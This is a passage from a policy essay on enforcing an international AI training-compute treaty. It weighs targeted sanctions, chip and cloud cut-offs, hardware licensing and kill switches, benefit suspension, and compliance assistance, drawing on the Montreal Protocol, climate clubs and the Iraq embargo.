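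By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 and refusing 31, according to the United Nations (2024). The 71 listings were not necessarily mistakes, because the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now, and some people had cut their ties. Still, the figures suggest that lists become outdated without independent review.

The Ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaeda and ISIL list. Biersteker and van den Herik found that 520 of the UN's 864 listings in 2024 were on other lists, including those for nuclear proliferation, the closest parallel to AI. People on these other lists can turn only to the Focal Point, which the Council strengthened in 2024 but did not allow to make recommendations. All 17 court challenges to UN listings since 2017 have come from people and firms without access to the Ombudsperson, so the office seems to have reduced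 litigation as well as unfairness.

An AI agreement would benefit from creating such an office at the start. Evidence of a secret training run may come from spies, and a government that will not reveal it could lose in court, as the EU did. A report by the agreement's own inspectors would hold up much better in court.

### Whom to list after an illegal training run

The MIRI drafts mention asset restrictions and visa bans as steps to try before force, but leave open whose assets and visas. The UN's first list for Iran's nuclear programme, in December 2006, gives a better idea. It named ten organisations and twelve people, among them Iran's atomic energy agency, firms that supplied the enrichment plants and the managers of the sites at Natanz and Arak. The corresponding list for the run in the undeclared warehouse might look like this:

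| Possible target | Part in the violation | Likely measures | Who else might suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Ran the chips | Asset freeze, ban on dealing | Hospitals and firms that rent its servers |
| Ministry that paid | Ordered or financed the run | Freezes and travel bans on the officials who approved it | Their families |
| Chip brokers | Bought the chips and hid the real buyer | Asset freeze, confiscation of profits | Their lawful customers |
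| Senior staff | Directed the run | Travel ban, asset freeze | Their families and colleagues |

The UN guidelines encourage states that list an organisation to also list its decision-makers, which makes it harder for those people to close the firm and open another. Freezing a whole ministry's funds would be cruder, since the ministry that paid for the run may also pay for universities. Many junior engineers may not know whether their employer declared a run, so a sensible rule would reach only people who knew it was undeclared and had the authority to stop it.

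Few people are involved. The technical report on DeepSeek-R1, whose training would have broken the draft treaty's limit, credits roughly two hundred people, and perhaps a dozen could have approved or stopped a project of that size. Sanctioning a dozen people and a few firms barely harms the rest of the population, at least if the operator has few other customers.

Firms that break a limit on training runs can be hard to find. The thousand H100 chips that could pass the MIRI draft's limit in twelve days would cost some 30 million dollars, at about 30,000 dollars each, and thousands of firms could afford that. The case for listing violators is therefore stronger for the largest runs, which few organisations can attempt and which leave records of chip orders and electricity contracts.

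Individual sanctions also give other states something to bargain with. A government may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, but a sanctioned broker can hand over invoices and a sanctioned engineer can tell inspectors where the machines are. Other states can take them off the sanctions list in return, an incentive that an embargo doesn't offer.

### Compensation and replacement

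One objection is that the state can compensate sanctioned officials. A government that gains 100 billion dollars by breaking an agreement can repay its thousand officials the 10 billion frozen in the earlier example and keep 90 billion. It can also give them medals. Being on a foreign sanctions list may even help an official whose career depends on the regime, because it shows loyalty.

Firms are easier to replace than people. A listed operator can move its contracts to a new company, and the Targeted Sanctions Consortium found targets hiding behind front companies, stockpiling in advance and relying on relatives. Transparency International's *The circumvention of sanctions* suggests listing family members too as one remedy. Doing so revives the dispute at Bonn and Berlin and punishes people for who their relatives are. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled an EU freeze on the son of a Burmese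 businessman because he had been listed only for the family tie.

A travel ban on engineers can help the violating state. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and many could work abroad, so a ban may keep in the country the people whose departure would hurt the programme most. It would be wiser to exempt anyone who leaves the programme.

Defenders can answer that a state cannot make up for every loss. It can refund an official's savings but cannot give his daughter a place at a foreign university. A company set up to replace a sanctioned one still needs chips, and suppliers who check its real owner may refuse to sell them. These arguments are weakest for a state laboratory with its own stock of chips and no business abroad. A big cloud company with foreign customers has far more to lose, although sanctioning it would also harm those customers.

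Brokers are the most promising targets for sanctions. Many work in third countries whose governments gain nothing from the illegal run and have no reason to compensate them, and they need ordinary banks to move their money. Brokers also decide early whether to fill a suspicious order, such as one for a thousand chips from an unknown buyer who won't disclose their destination, when the threat of sanctions can still prevent the run.

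## The case for cutting off AI chips and computing power

A broker who refuses a suspicious order for chips can stop a training run before it starts and harm only the buyer. Some advocates of AI limits want governments to apply this approach to any state that breaks an agreement, by cutting off its access to new chips, the machines that make them and rented computing power. The state would then struggle to break the agreement again.

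Sanctions punish a state for a violation, while a chip cut-off mainly reduces what the state gains from it. A cut-off can do this to some extent even after a training run has finished, because one copy of a model needs only a few chips but serving a whole country takes many thousands. A state that kept the model but lost the chips would keep some military and scientific uses and lose most of the commercial benefit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, compares AI chips to uranium, whose owners could set rules and negotiate treaties in the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

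The moral case for cutting off AI chips and computing power is that it should do much less harm than a broad trade embargo, because families need food, medicine and wages every week and hardly any of them need an AI chip.

### Why chips can be withheld

Several steps of chip-making each depend on one to three firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but does not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the advanced processors at their core. Scher and colleagues put its share at around 90% and think only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. TSMC must print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

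Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that feed it data. Koopmanschap and Barten name three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC of comparable scale or quality for this step.

Four governments therefore have unusual power. The Netherlands alone could stop sales of EUV machines, and South Korea and the United States together could stop sales of the memory. An oil embargo, by contrast, needs dozens of exporters to cooperate. China is the main exception because it has an emerging supply chain of its own and already makes some notable AI chips.

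Controlling the supply chain does not stop a state from using chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. If each Chinese chip matched an H100, one percent of them running at full speed could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 hours.

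### Refusing chips, machines and cloud access

The table lists five ways to withhold computing power, from mildest to most severe. The last column shows how many of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include each one.

| Measure | What it stops | Status in late 2026 | Proposals, of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new AI chips | Growth and replacement of the stock | In use | 3 |
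| Refuse chip-making machines | Home production | In use | 2 |
| Close rented cloud access | Use of chips abroad | In use since November 2026 | 1 |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Chips already delivered, when the licence lapses | Design only | 3 |
| Kill switches | Chips already delivered, at once | Design only | 4 |

Governments already use export controls, but more proposals include kill switches. Most of the proposals focus on chips that members already hold, which export controls cannot affect.

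*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ties chip sales to compliance. Its "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would forbid members to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has a looser link. Its agency would presume against sales to non-members and in favour of sales to members, and a member that broke the rules would still count as a member. Since the agency must approve every transfer, it could refuse sales to the violator. Scher and colleagues do not list that refusal among their penalties, and probably should.

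Refusing a state new chips works slowly, because AI chips stay useful for a few years and software improves in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a state stuck with 10,000 chips could do what takes 90,000 today. Their draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would slow these gains if states obeyed it.

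Refusing to sell chip-making machines works even more slowly, but the effect lasts longer, because a factory can produce chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Their draft therefore requires both the United States and China to consent to every sale of these machines, even when the buyer is a member in good standing.

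A state without chips can rent them. Scher and colleagues would let non-members keep renting from monitored data centres, though they mention a ban as an option. The United States has gone further with a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires suppliers to get a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that give "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop firms from getting round its limits on shipments.

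Unlike that rule, which sorts customers by nationality, a penalty could target them by conduct. A cloud company can suspend one laboratory's account in minutes, leave a hospital in the same country alone, and restore the account on the day the state complies. No other measure in the table is as precise. But the laboratory can open a new account through a front company, so Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want providers to verify who their customers are.

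### Chips that stop working

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose offline licensing, which could stop chips that a state already owns. A security component on the chip would check for a licence that a regulator has signed with a secret digital key. The licence would cover a period of time or a number of operations, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. Owners could load the next licence from a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection. The regulator could penalise an owner by refusing to sign a new licence.

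The right length for a licence depends on the size of the data centre. An H100 can perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Ten thousand of them on daily licences would stay just under the draft's limit until the next renewal, but a hundred thousand would pass it in less than three hours. Hourly licences would keep the larger data centre under the limit too, but then a fault at the regulator could, within an hour, cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the chips.

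Nobody has yet built a hardware lock that rival states could rely on. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware measures in particular are not ready for use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected good on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and adding them to existing chips to take another one or two.

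The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers were negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, is more modest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would require exported chips to have a mechanism, such as audits or location signals, that helps show whether someone has diverted them. Nothing in the quoted passages would switch a chip off. Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that they could do it.

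Until the technology is ready, inspectors could do this work in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, owners must switch off hardware whose use the agency cannot verify, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that it stays off. Such a shutdown is possible today, but only if the violator lets the inspectors in.

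### Who holds the keys

Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to deter withdrawal, though they leave all three out of their own draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. States could also build chips that keep running only with several governments' approval, or place important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

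If chips can run only with the approval of every government that holds a key, one government can stop a rival's AI by withholding its approval. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, suggest instead that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. The chips would then run until enough governments agreed to stop them, and a violator with an ally among the key-holders might never be cut off. No arrangement of keys avoids both problems, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback, which would lessen them.

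Rivals also have to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a security processor for every chip, and that the chip could lock whenever the processors disagreed. They guess that the second processor might raise the cost of security from perhaps 5% of the chip's price to 10%. The design would prevent either bloc from secretly unlocking its own chips, but a hidden fault in one processor could still shut down the other bloc's chips. Suspicion about hidden functions in chips already affects sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building them.

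Factories would need checks too. Aarne and Petrie propose that testers closely examine one finished chip in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the testers would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. A thousand H100s are enough to exceed the draft's limit, so a state willing to take that risk could still get what it needs. With 3,000 altered chips, the chance of exposure rises to 95%.

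*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers having a state fit its military data centres with a device that automatically cuts their power if the state breaks a commitment. The state could evade this by building new AI systems without the device, so the plan would also cut power if such systems were discovered. Its weak point is still the difficulty of detecting them.

A kill switch that permanently destroys chips also fits badly with the law of countermeasures, under which measures should be reversible where possible. Letting a licence lapse fits much better, because the regulator can sign a new one.

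### Disabling a data centre

If a state ignores every other measure, other states may try to disable the data centre. The MIRI drafts permit this as a last resort. Scher and colleagues add that gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to shut down, and they expect the prospect of a shutdown to deter violations.

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it gains nothing by trying. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary. They think this deterrence already exists without a treaty,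 but want rivals to agree on the steps in advance so that nobody mistakes one for the start of a war.

To protect civilians, they propose building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They want inspections so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites, because many data centres already stand near cities and others could probably shut them down without much harm to bystanders. Remote sites would protect people living nearby, but not those who depend on the servers. Remoteness might also make an attack more tempting, since the attacker would expect to kill fewer people.

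*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critical responses, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" and a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. One problem is that a training run may look like any other use of a data centre, whereas everyone would notice a nuclear attack. A government that suspects a rival is close to success has a reason to strike early, and a government that fears a strike has a reason to hide its work. The threat of a strike is more credible against huge projects that take months than against a run that finishes in a day.

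### Hospitals, schools and ordinary chips

Many people depend on AI chips they don't own. Hospitals use AI to read scans, schools use it for teaching and firms use it to answer customers, often on the same kinds of chips that train new models. Baker and colleagues object that American export controls apply to whole countries and so affect harmless uses along with military ones. They would prefer to check how buyers use their chips.

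A penalty could restrict training AI models while still allowing a country to run them, because training requires large numbers of chips to exchange data constantly and running a model requires much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting a data centre's chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Such a data centre could still run a model that answers a doctor's questions but could not efficiently train a large one. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would still have to check that the data centre was not running the illegal model, and better methods of training across slow links would weaken the restriction.

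The MIRI team's agreement would cause wider harm. Article VI forbids selling AI chips or other advanced chips to states outside the agreement unless the agency authorises it. It defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, or a finer one. Phones, laptops, cars and medical equipment all contain such chips. If the agency authorised few sales, a state that withdrew, or never joined, would face something close to a broad embargo. Exempting consumer and medical goods would remove most of this harm without weakening the agreement much.

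### A supply of one's own

A government that expects others to cut off its chips has a strong reason to make its own. Even a state that never intends to break an agreement may not want its hospitals to depend on computing power that foreigners can cut off. The penalty also helps local chipmakers, because they gain the customers that foreign suppliers lose. Each use of the penalty, and perhaps each threat of it, can therefore make the next one less effective.

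Defenders reply that a country would need a long time to become able to make its own chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because the plants are too large and complex, and expect this to hold for some years. As dangerous models come to need less computing power, simpler and smaller factories will be enough. But a state starting now would probably find it easier to hide chips it already owns than to build a secret factory.

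A country with an economy the size of Kenya's could not afford to build its own supply of advanced chips, so a cut-off would work against it for as long as the suppliers cooperated. China can build its own supply and has started to, so the threat is weakest against one of the two states most able to carry out a dangerous training run. The other, the United States, is home to two of the suppliers, Nvidia and Micron.

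## The case for withholding shared benefits and helping states comply

A chip cut-off works only against a state that depends on foreign suppliers. Some advocates of AI limits would rather have the agreement create benefits that governments value, such as research funds, chips for approved uses, votes in the governing body and access to members' markets. If a member breaks the rules, the others suspend some of these benefits. The penalty should then leave the violator no worse off than a country that never joined.

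Withdrawing a shared benefit is easier to defend than taking away something a country had before the agreement. It is also legally simpler, because members accept the terms when they join. Suspending a benefit therefore breaks no promise to the violator, and the strict conditions on countermeasures mostly do not apply.

A related view is that most breaches need no penalty. Its supporters think that governments usually fall short because they lack money, trained inspectors or a clear rule, and that other members should help them comply.

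### How much there must be to lose

The inequality p × C > G still applies, where C is now the value of the lost benefits. To deter the 100-billion-dollar run in the earlier example, members would have to withhold benefits worth more than 200 billion dollars, or more than 20 billion a year for ten years. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals, has received around 5 billion dollars since 1991 for all its recipients. A fund of that size cannot deter such a violation, but the threat of losing access to large markets or advanced chips might.

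Withholding a benefit also works as a penalty only if non-members cannot get that benefit elsewhere. If any country can buy the same chips on the open market, a violator loses nothing when members stop sharing theirs. Members can make the penalty larger by treating non-members worse, but leaving a violator "no worse off than a non-member" is then less reassuring.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not firms. To earn a certificate, a state would adopt common safety rules and show that its regulators can enforce them. In one version, governments would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Under a licence, a firm could go ahead once it had given regulators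 details of its data and hardware and the risks had been evaluated. The MIRI draft instead bans training runs above the same FLOP threshold.

The IAIO's members would have to impose any penalties, because the IAIO could not do so itself. They would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states. After some lead time, a state would need these import laws to keep its own certificate.

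This last rule matters most for deterrence. Normally, some government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. Here trade would stop by default, and a government that wanted to keep trading would have to persuade the others to change the rules. That should raise p. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could collapse if a few key markets left. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, suggests that a few major players could start it.

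Aviation and shipping already work roughly this way. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulators fall short of international standards, and ports can turn away or detain ships from states that fail to meet shipping standards. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues caution that money laundering is hard to measure, so the figures may reflect improvements in laws more than reductions in crime.

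The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence use. It could therefore penalise a government that ignored a private firm's training run in the undeclared warehouse, but not one that operated the warehouse for its army.

### Who would pay for an import ban

If a country lost its certificate, its AI firms would lose foreign customers, as intended. But a clothing factory that used a local model to plan how it cuts fabric would also lose foreign customers. A factory in a certified country that had used the same model might lose them too, because the ban depends on where the AI was trained. Importers everywhere would have to find out which AI was used to make each product, and some would probably stop buying from the country altogether to be safe.

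The more products people design with AI, the closer such a ban comes to a broad embargo. Members could limit it to AI services and goods that contain an AI system, which would spare the clothing factory. The narrower ban would still do members some harm, since their consumers would lose products they wanted and their governments would collect no revenue, which a tariff would bring in.

### Nordhaus's climate club

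The economist William Nordhaus built a proposal for climate policy on that advantage. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, even if it doesn't cut its own, so each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) suggests that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide and put the same tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He simulated 15 regions deciding whether to join, at four carbon prices and with tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

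| Agreed carbon price, dollars per tonne | Result with a tariff |
|---|---|
| 12.50 or 25 | From 3% upwards, the club achieves all the gains of full cooperation |
| 50 | From 5% upwards, it achieves nearly all of them |
| 100 | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In one example, the price is 25 dollars, the other rich countries have joined and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would cost it a net 8.2 billion dollars a year. With a 4% tariff, it would lose 15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out, and gain 36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the 8.2 billion cost, joining leaves it 44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

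Members gain from tariffs because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep a large market. Nordhaus counts this as a strength, since governments are more likely to impose a penalty that benefits them. But the gain also gives members a reason to delay readmitting a country that has returned to compliance. The gain is uncertain, too. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore almost the whole cost of the 2018 US tariffs.

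Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate against a climate club's tariffs. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) allows retaliation, and the club still works. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the carbon price as high as possible without driving any country away, so nobody has to impose the tariffs. A club founded by the EU alone achieves 33% of the best possible cut in emissions, and one founded by the EU, the United States and China achieves 68%.

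They also tested border taxes based on the carbon in each product, which achieved only 3.4% of what ideal carbon prices everywhere would, partly because many polluting goods never cross a border. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would have the same weakness, because it would not affect a model that a government uses only at home. A tariff on all of that country's imports would put pressure on its government, but only by hurting coffee growers and shoemakers who had no part in the violation.

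The climate proposals already include some safeguards for bystanders. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) describes a club whose members would impose a surcharge of at most 10% and exempt an agreed list of green products. An AI club could exempt goods that poor households depend on for income.

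For AI, the problem is that the penalty is too small. The 15.6 billion dollars that the United States would lose is about 0.1% of its output at the time. Over ten years the loss comes to 156 billion, less than the 200 billion needed in the earlier example. Tariffs this low could persuade a hesitant government to join an agreement or fund a proper regulator, but they would not stop a government that thought a secret model would decide its place in the world.

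### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) relies more on rewards. He proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep chips and cloud computing from outsiders who would undercut the rules. Poorer members could receive cheap access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing time or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and software.

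He warns that a state could take the shared chips and models and then defect. Members can reduce that risk by lending benefits instead of giving them away. They can cancel a ministry's computing time in a foreign data centre overnight, but they cannot recall a model that the ministry has copied. But governments fear depending on others, so the benefits that are easiest to suspend are often the least attractive.

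Withdrawing a benefit can also leave a clinic worse off than if its country had never joined, when the clinic has replaced its own staff or software with subsidised AI. To limit the harm, members could start by suspending privileges that matter to officials, such as votes and committee seats, as the members of the chemical weapons treaty did with Syria. They could then stop new projects, and either exempt clinics and schools or cut their access last. The EU faced a similar choice when it froze funds for Hungary and Poland.

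### Should other states manage or enforce?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, thought that debates about treaties paid too much attention to penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that states generally intend to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate the terms themselves, so they seldom sign agreements they don't want to carry out, and deciding each day whether to comply would be exhausting. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or skills, or the time it takes to change an economy. Sanctions fix none of these problems, and they are costly and mostly available to powerful states.

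The Chayeses would manage such failures by having governments report what they have done, letting others ask questions, and having experts work out what is going wrong and how to fix it. Governments come under pressure because they must repeatedly explain themselves to other governments whose cooperation they need. Some shortfall is tolerable as long as the treaty still achieves its purpose.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is high and penalties are rare, but argued that this is because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. They called the change that a treaty requires its depth. A state can gain a lot by cheating on a deep treaty while others keep their word, so the penalty has to be larger, and governments avoid deep treaties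 that they cannot enforce. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

If states capped training runs at 10³⁰ FLOP, which nobody is close to reaching, every government would comply without penalties. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would force the leading AI companies to stop building their main products. The draft would be one of the deepest treaties ever signed, so the warning from Downs and his co-authors fully applies to it.

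### The Montreal Protocol and Russia

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is a good test of the dispute because it required more than most treaties. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, and later agreed to a full phase-out, due in industrialised countries by the start of 1996. Developing countries had more time and could draw on the Multilateral Fund. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with states outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers.

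When a member falls short, the case goes to a committee of ten governments. Another member can raise it, as can the treaty's secretariat, and a state can report itself if it has tried in good faith and cannot comply. The committee looks for a friendly solution and reports to the annual meeting of all members, which decides what to do. It has an agreed list of measures:

- help with data, technology, training or money
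- a formal caution
- suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade, technology transfer and funding

In 1995 Russia and several neighbours told the other members that they would miss the 1996 deadline. Russia's economy had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, and it asked for more time. The members agreed to support international aid on condition that Russia supplied data on its production of the chemicals and a plan for ending it. They also restricted its exports of them, except to some other former Soviet states. The meeting adopted the decision despite Russia's objection.

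The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, provided about 60 million dollars to help Russian firms switch to other chemicals. In 1998 ten governments promised about 19 million more to close the factories that made CFCs. Production stopped at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

The Chayeses' supporters can point out that Russia announced its failure openly and complied once it had the money. Their critics can reply that the money came with conditions, and that the limits on exports were in effect a penalty. Both are right, and the combination of aid and export limits harmed Russians far less than a trade embargo would have. But the delay did some harm to people elsewhere, because smugglers were selling Russian CFCs abroad in the mid-1990s. The sums were also tiny, and Russia was not giving up anything it thought vital to its power.

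A later, secret violation came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although governments declared almost no production. The scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and punished offenders, and emissions soon fell. The other members imposed no penalty on China.

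This is encouraging for cases where a firm has hidden its activities from its own government. However, monitoring stations on other continents can measure CFCs in the air, while a finished training run leaves no such trace.

### From suspension to assistance

Later environmental treaties have moved further towards helping states comply. Members of the Montreal Protocol still mention suspension in their warnings but have recently avoided using it. Under the harsher Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an industrialised country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall later with 30% added, and lost the right to sell emissions permits. In 2008 the protocol's enforcement body suspended Greece from emissions trading for poor record-keeping, and readmitted it about seven months later, once it had fixed the problem. Canada, which was far over its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave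 the protocol.

Suspension worked on Greece, which wanted to keep trading and could easily correct its records. Canada faced a much larger bill and avoided it by withdrawing. When a state can escape a penalty by leaving the treaty, it has no incentive to accept one that outweighs the benefits of staying.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a committee that can talk to a government, help it look for finance, recommend a plan, or publish a finding that the government failed to submit a required report, but cannot punish anyone. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals also offers help without the threat of suspension.

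Supporters of this shift argue that states now depend on one another so much that breaking the rules hurts the violator too. A country that neglects disease surveillance, for instance, is more exposed to the next pandemic. Downs and his co-authors would probably point out that under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and is not legally bound to meet it. Governments may have dropped the penalties because they had also dropped the obligations that penalties would have enforced.

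A government that thinks a dangerous AI model would threaten its own people has a self-interested reason to comply, even when nobody is watching. It lacks that reason if it thinks the danger is exaggerated or expects to control the model. Sharing test results and accident reports might therefore prevent some violations that a fund could not.

### Honest failures and secret runs

Some breaches of an AI agreement would resemble Russia's case. A small country might lack engineers who can inspect a data centre, and Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor firms on such a government's behalf. A rule might also be unclear about whether several smaller training runs that feed into one model count separately. In these cases penalties would achieve little, and the right response is to help the state comply or clarify the rule.

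Help is also useful when a firm deceives its government. A government has a reason to keep looking for illegal runs if it receives technical support instead of a penalty when it reports one. An agreement could offer this protection for a fixed number of days after discovery, as long as the government stops the run and admits inspectors.

A state laboratory that hides a training run already has the money to comply and understands the rule, so assistance would not remove any obstacle. Paying the government to stop could also encourage others to cheat and wait for an offer. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The aid did not prevent a secret programme. In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel deliveries stopped. Suspending them did not bring the country back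 into compliance, and a few weeks later it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Montreal procedure is also far too slow for a secret training run. Its committee normally meets twice a year, while an illegal run can finish in days. Under an AI agreement, members could instead stop supplying a state with new chips and computing time as soon as inspectors reported strong evidence of a violation, and resume if the state could explain the evidence. They would then not be supplying further runs while they debated whether the state had broken the agreement.

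Assistance becomes useful again once such a state is ready to give in. Its hospitals and universities may have relied on the chips it surrenders. If the other members offer these institutions computing time in monitored data centres from the day the chips leave, the government has less to lose by complying, and its people do not suffer for the surrender.

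## What broad sanctions do to populations and to governments

If suspended benefits and offers of help fail, the next step in the draft AI treaties is economic sanctions. The argument from stakes can justify an embargo that kills people if the embargo has a good chance of stopping a dangerous violation. The argument therefore depends on how many people embargoes kill and how often governments give way. Published estimates of child deaths in Iraq during the 1990s differ more than fivefold, and estimates of how often sanctions succeed run from under 5% to about 35%.

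### Iraq under embargo

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, including the oil exports that paid for most of its food. An American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army in early 1991, in a war that also wrecked power stations and waterworks. The Council then kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It lifted most of the restrictions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown Saddam Hussein.

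In 1991 UN officials responded to rising disease and malnutrition in Iraq by proposing to let it sell some oil and put the money into a UN-controlled account for food and medicine. According to The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions*, the Iraqi government rejected this as a violation of its sovereignty, turned down a larger version in 1995 and agreed only in 1996. The first deliveries under the Oil-for-Food programme arrived in 1997.

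Global Policy Forum, a campaign group, blamed the Security Council for shortages in Iraq under the UN's oil-for-food programme. It complained in 2002 that the UN deducted war reparations from the oil money, that the United States held up contracts for political reasons, and that less than 60% of the goods ordered had arrived. By its count, the programme brought in less than 200 dollars per person a year. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, later found that the Iraqi government had collected about 1.8 billion dollars in kickbacks and surcharges from companies in the programme. Saddam's government and the Council could each have relieved the shortages sooner, so it is hard to say how much of the suffering the embargo itself caused.

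### The claim of half a million dead children

In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran a large survey of mothers in Iraq with the Iraqi government's cooperation. In central and southern Iraq, deaths of children under five appeared to have risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1995–99. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) calls these the first reliable figures since 1991. Unicef calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. A similar number was already famous, because in 1996 a television interviewer had asked Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children, and she had answered, "we think the price is worth it".

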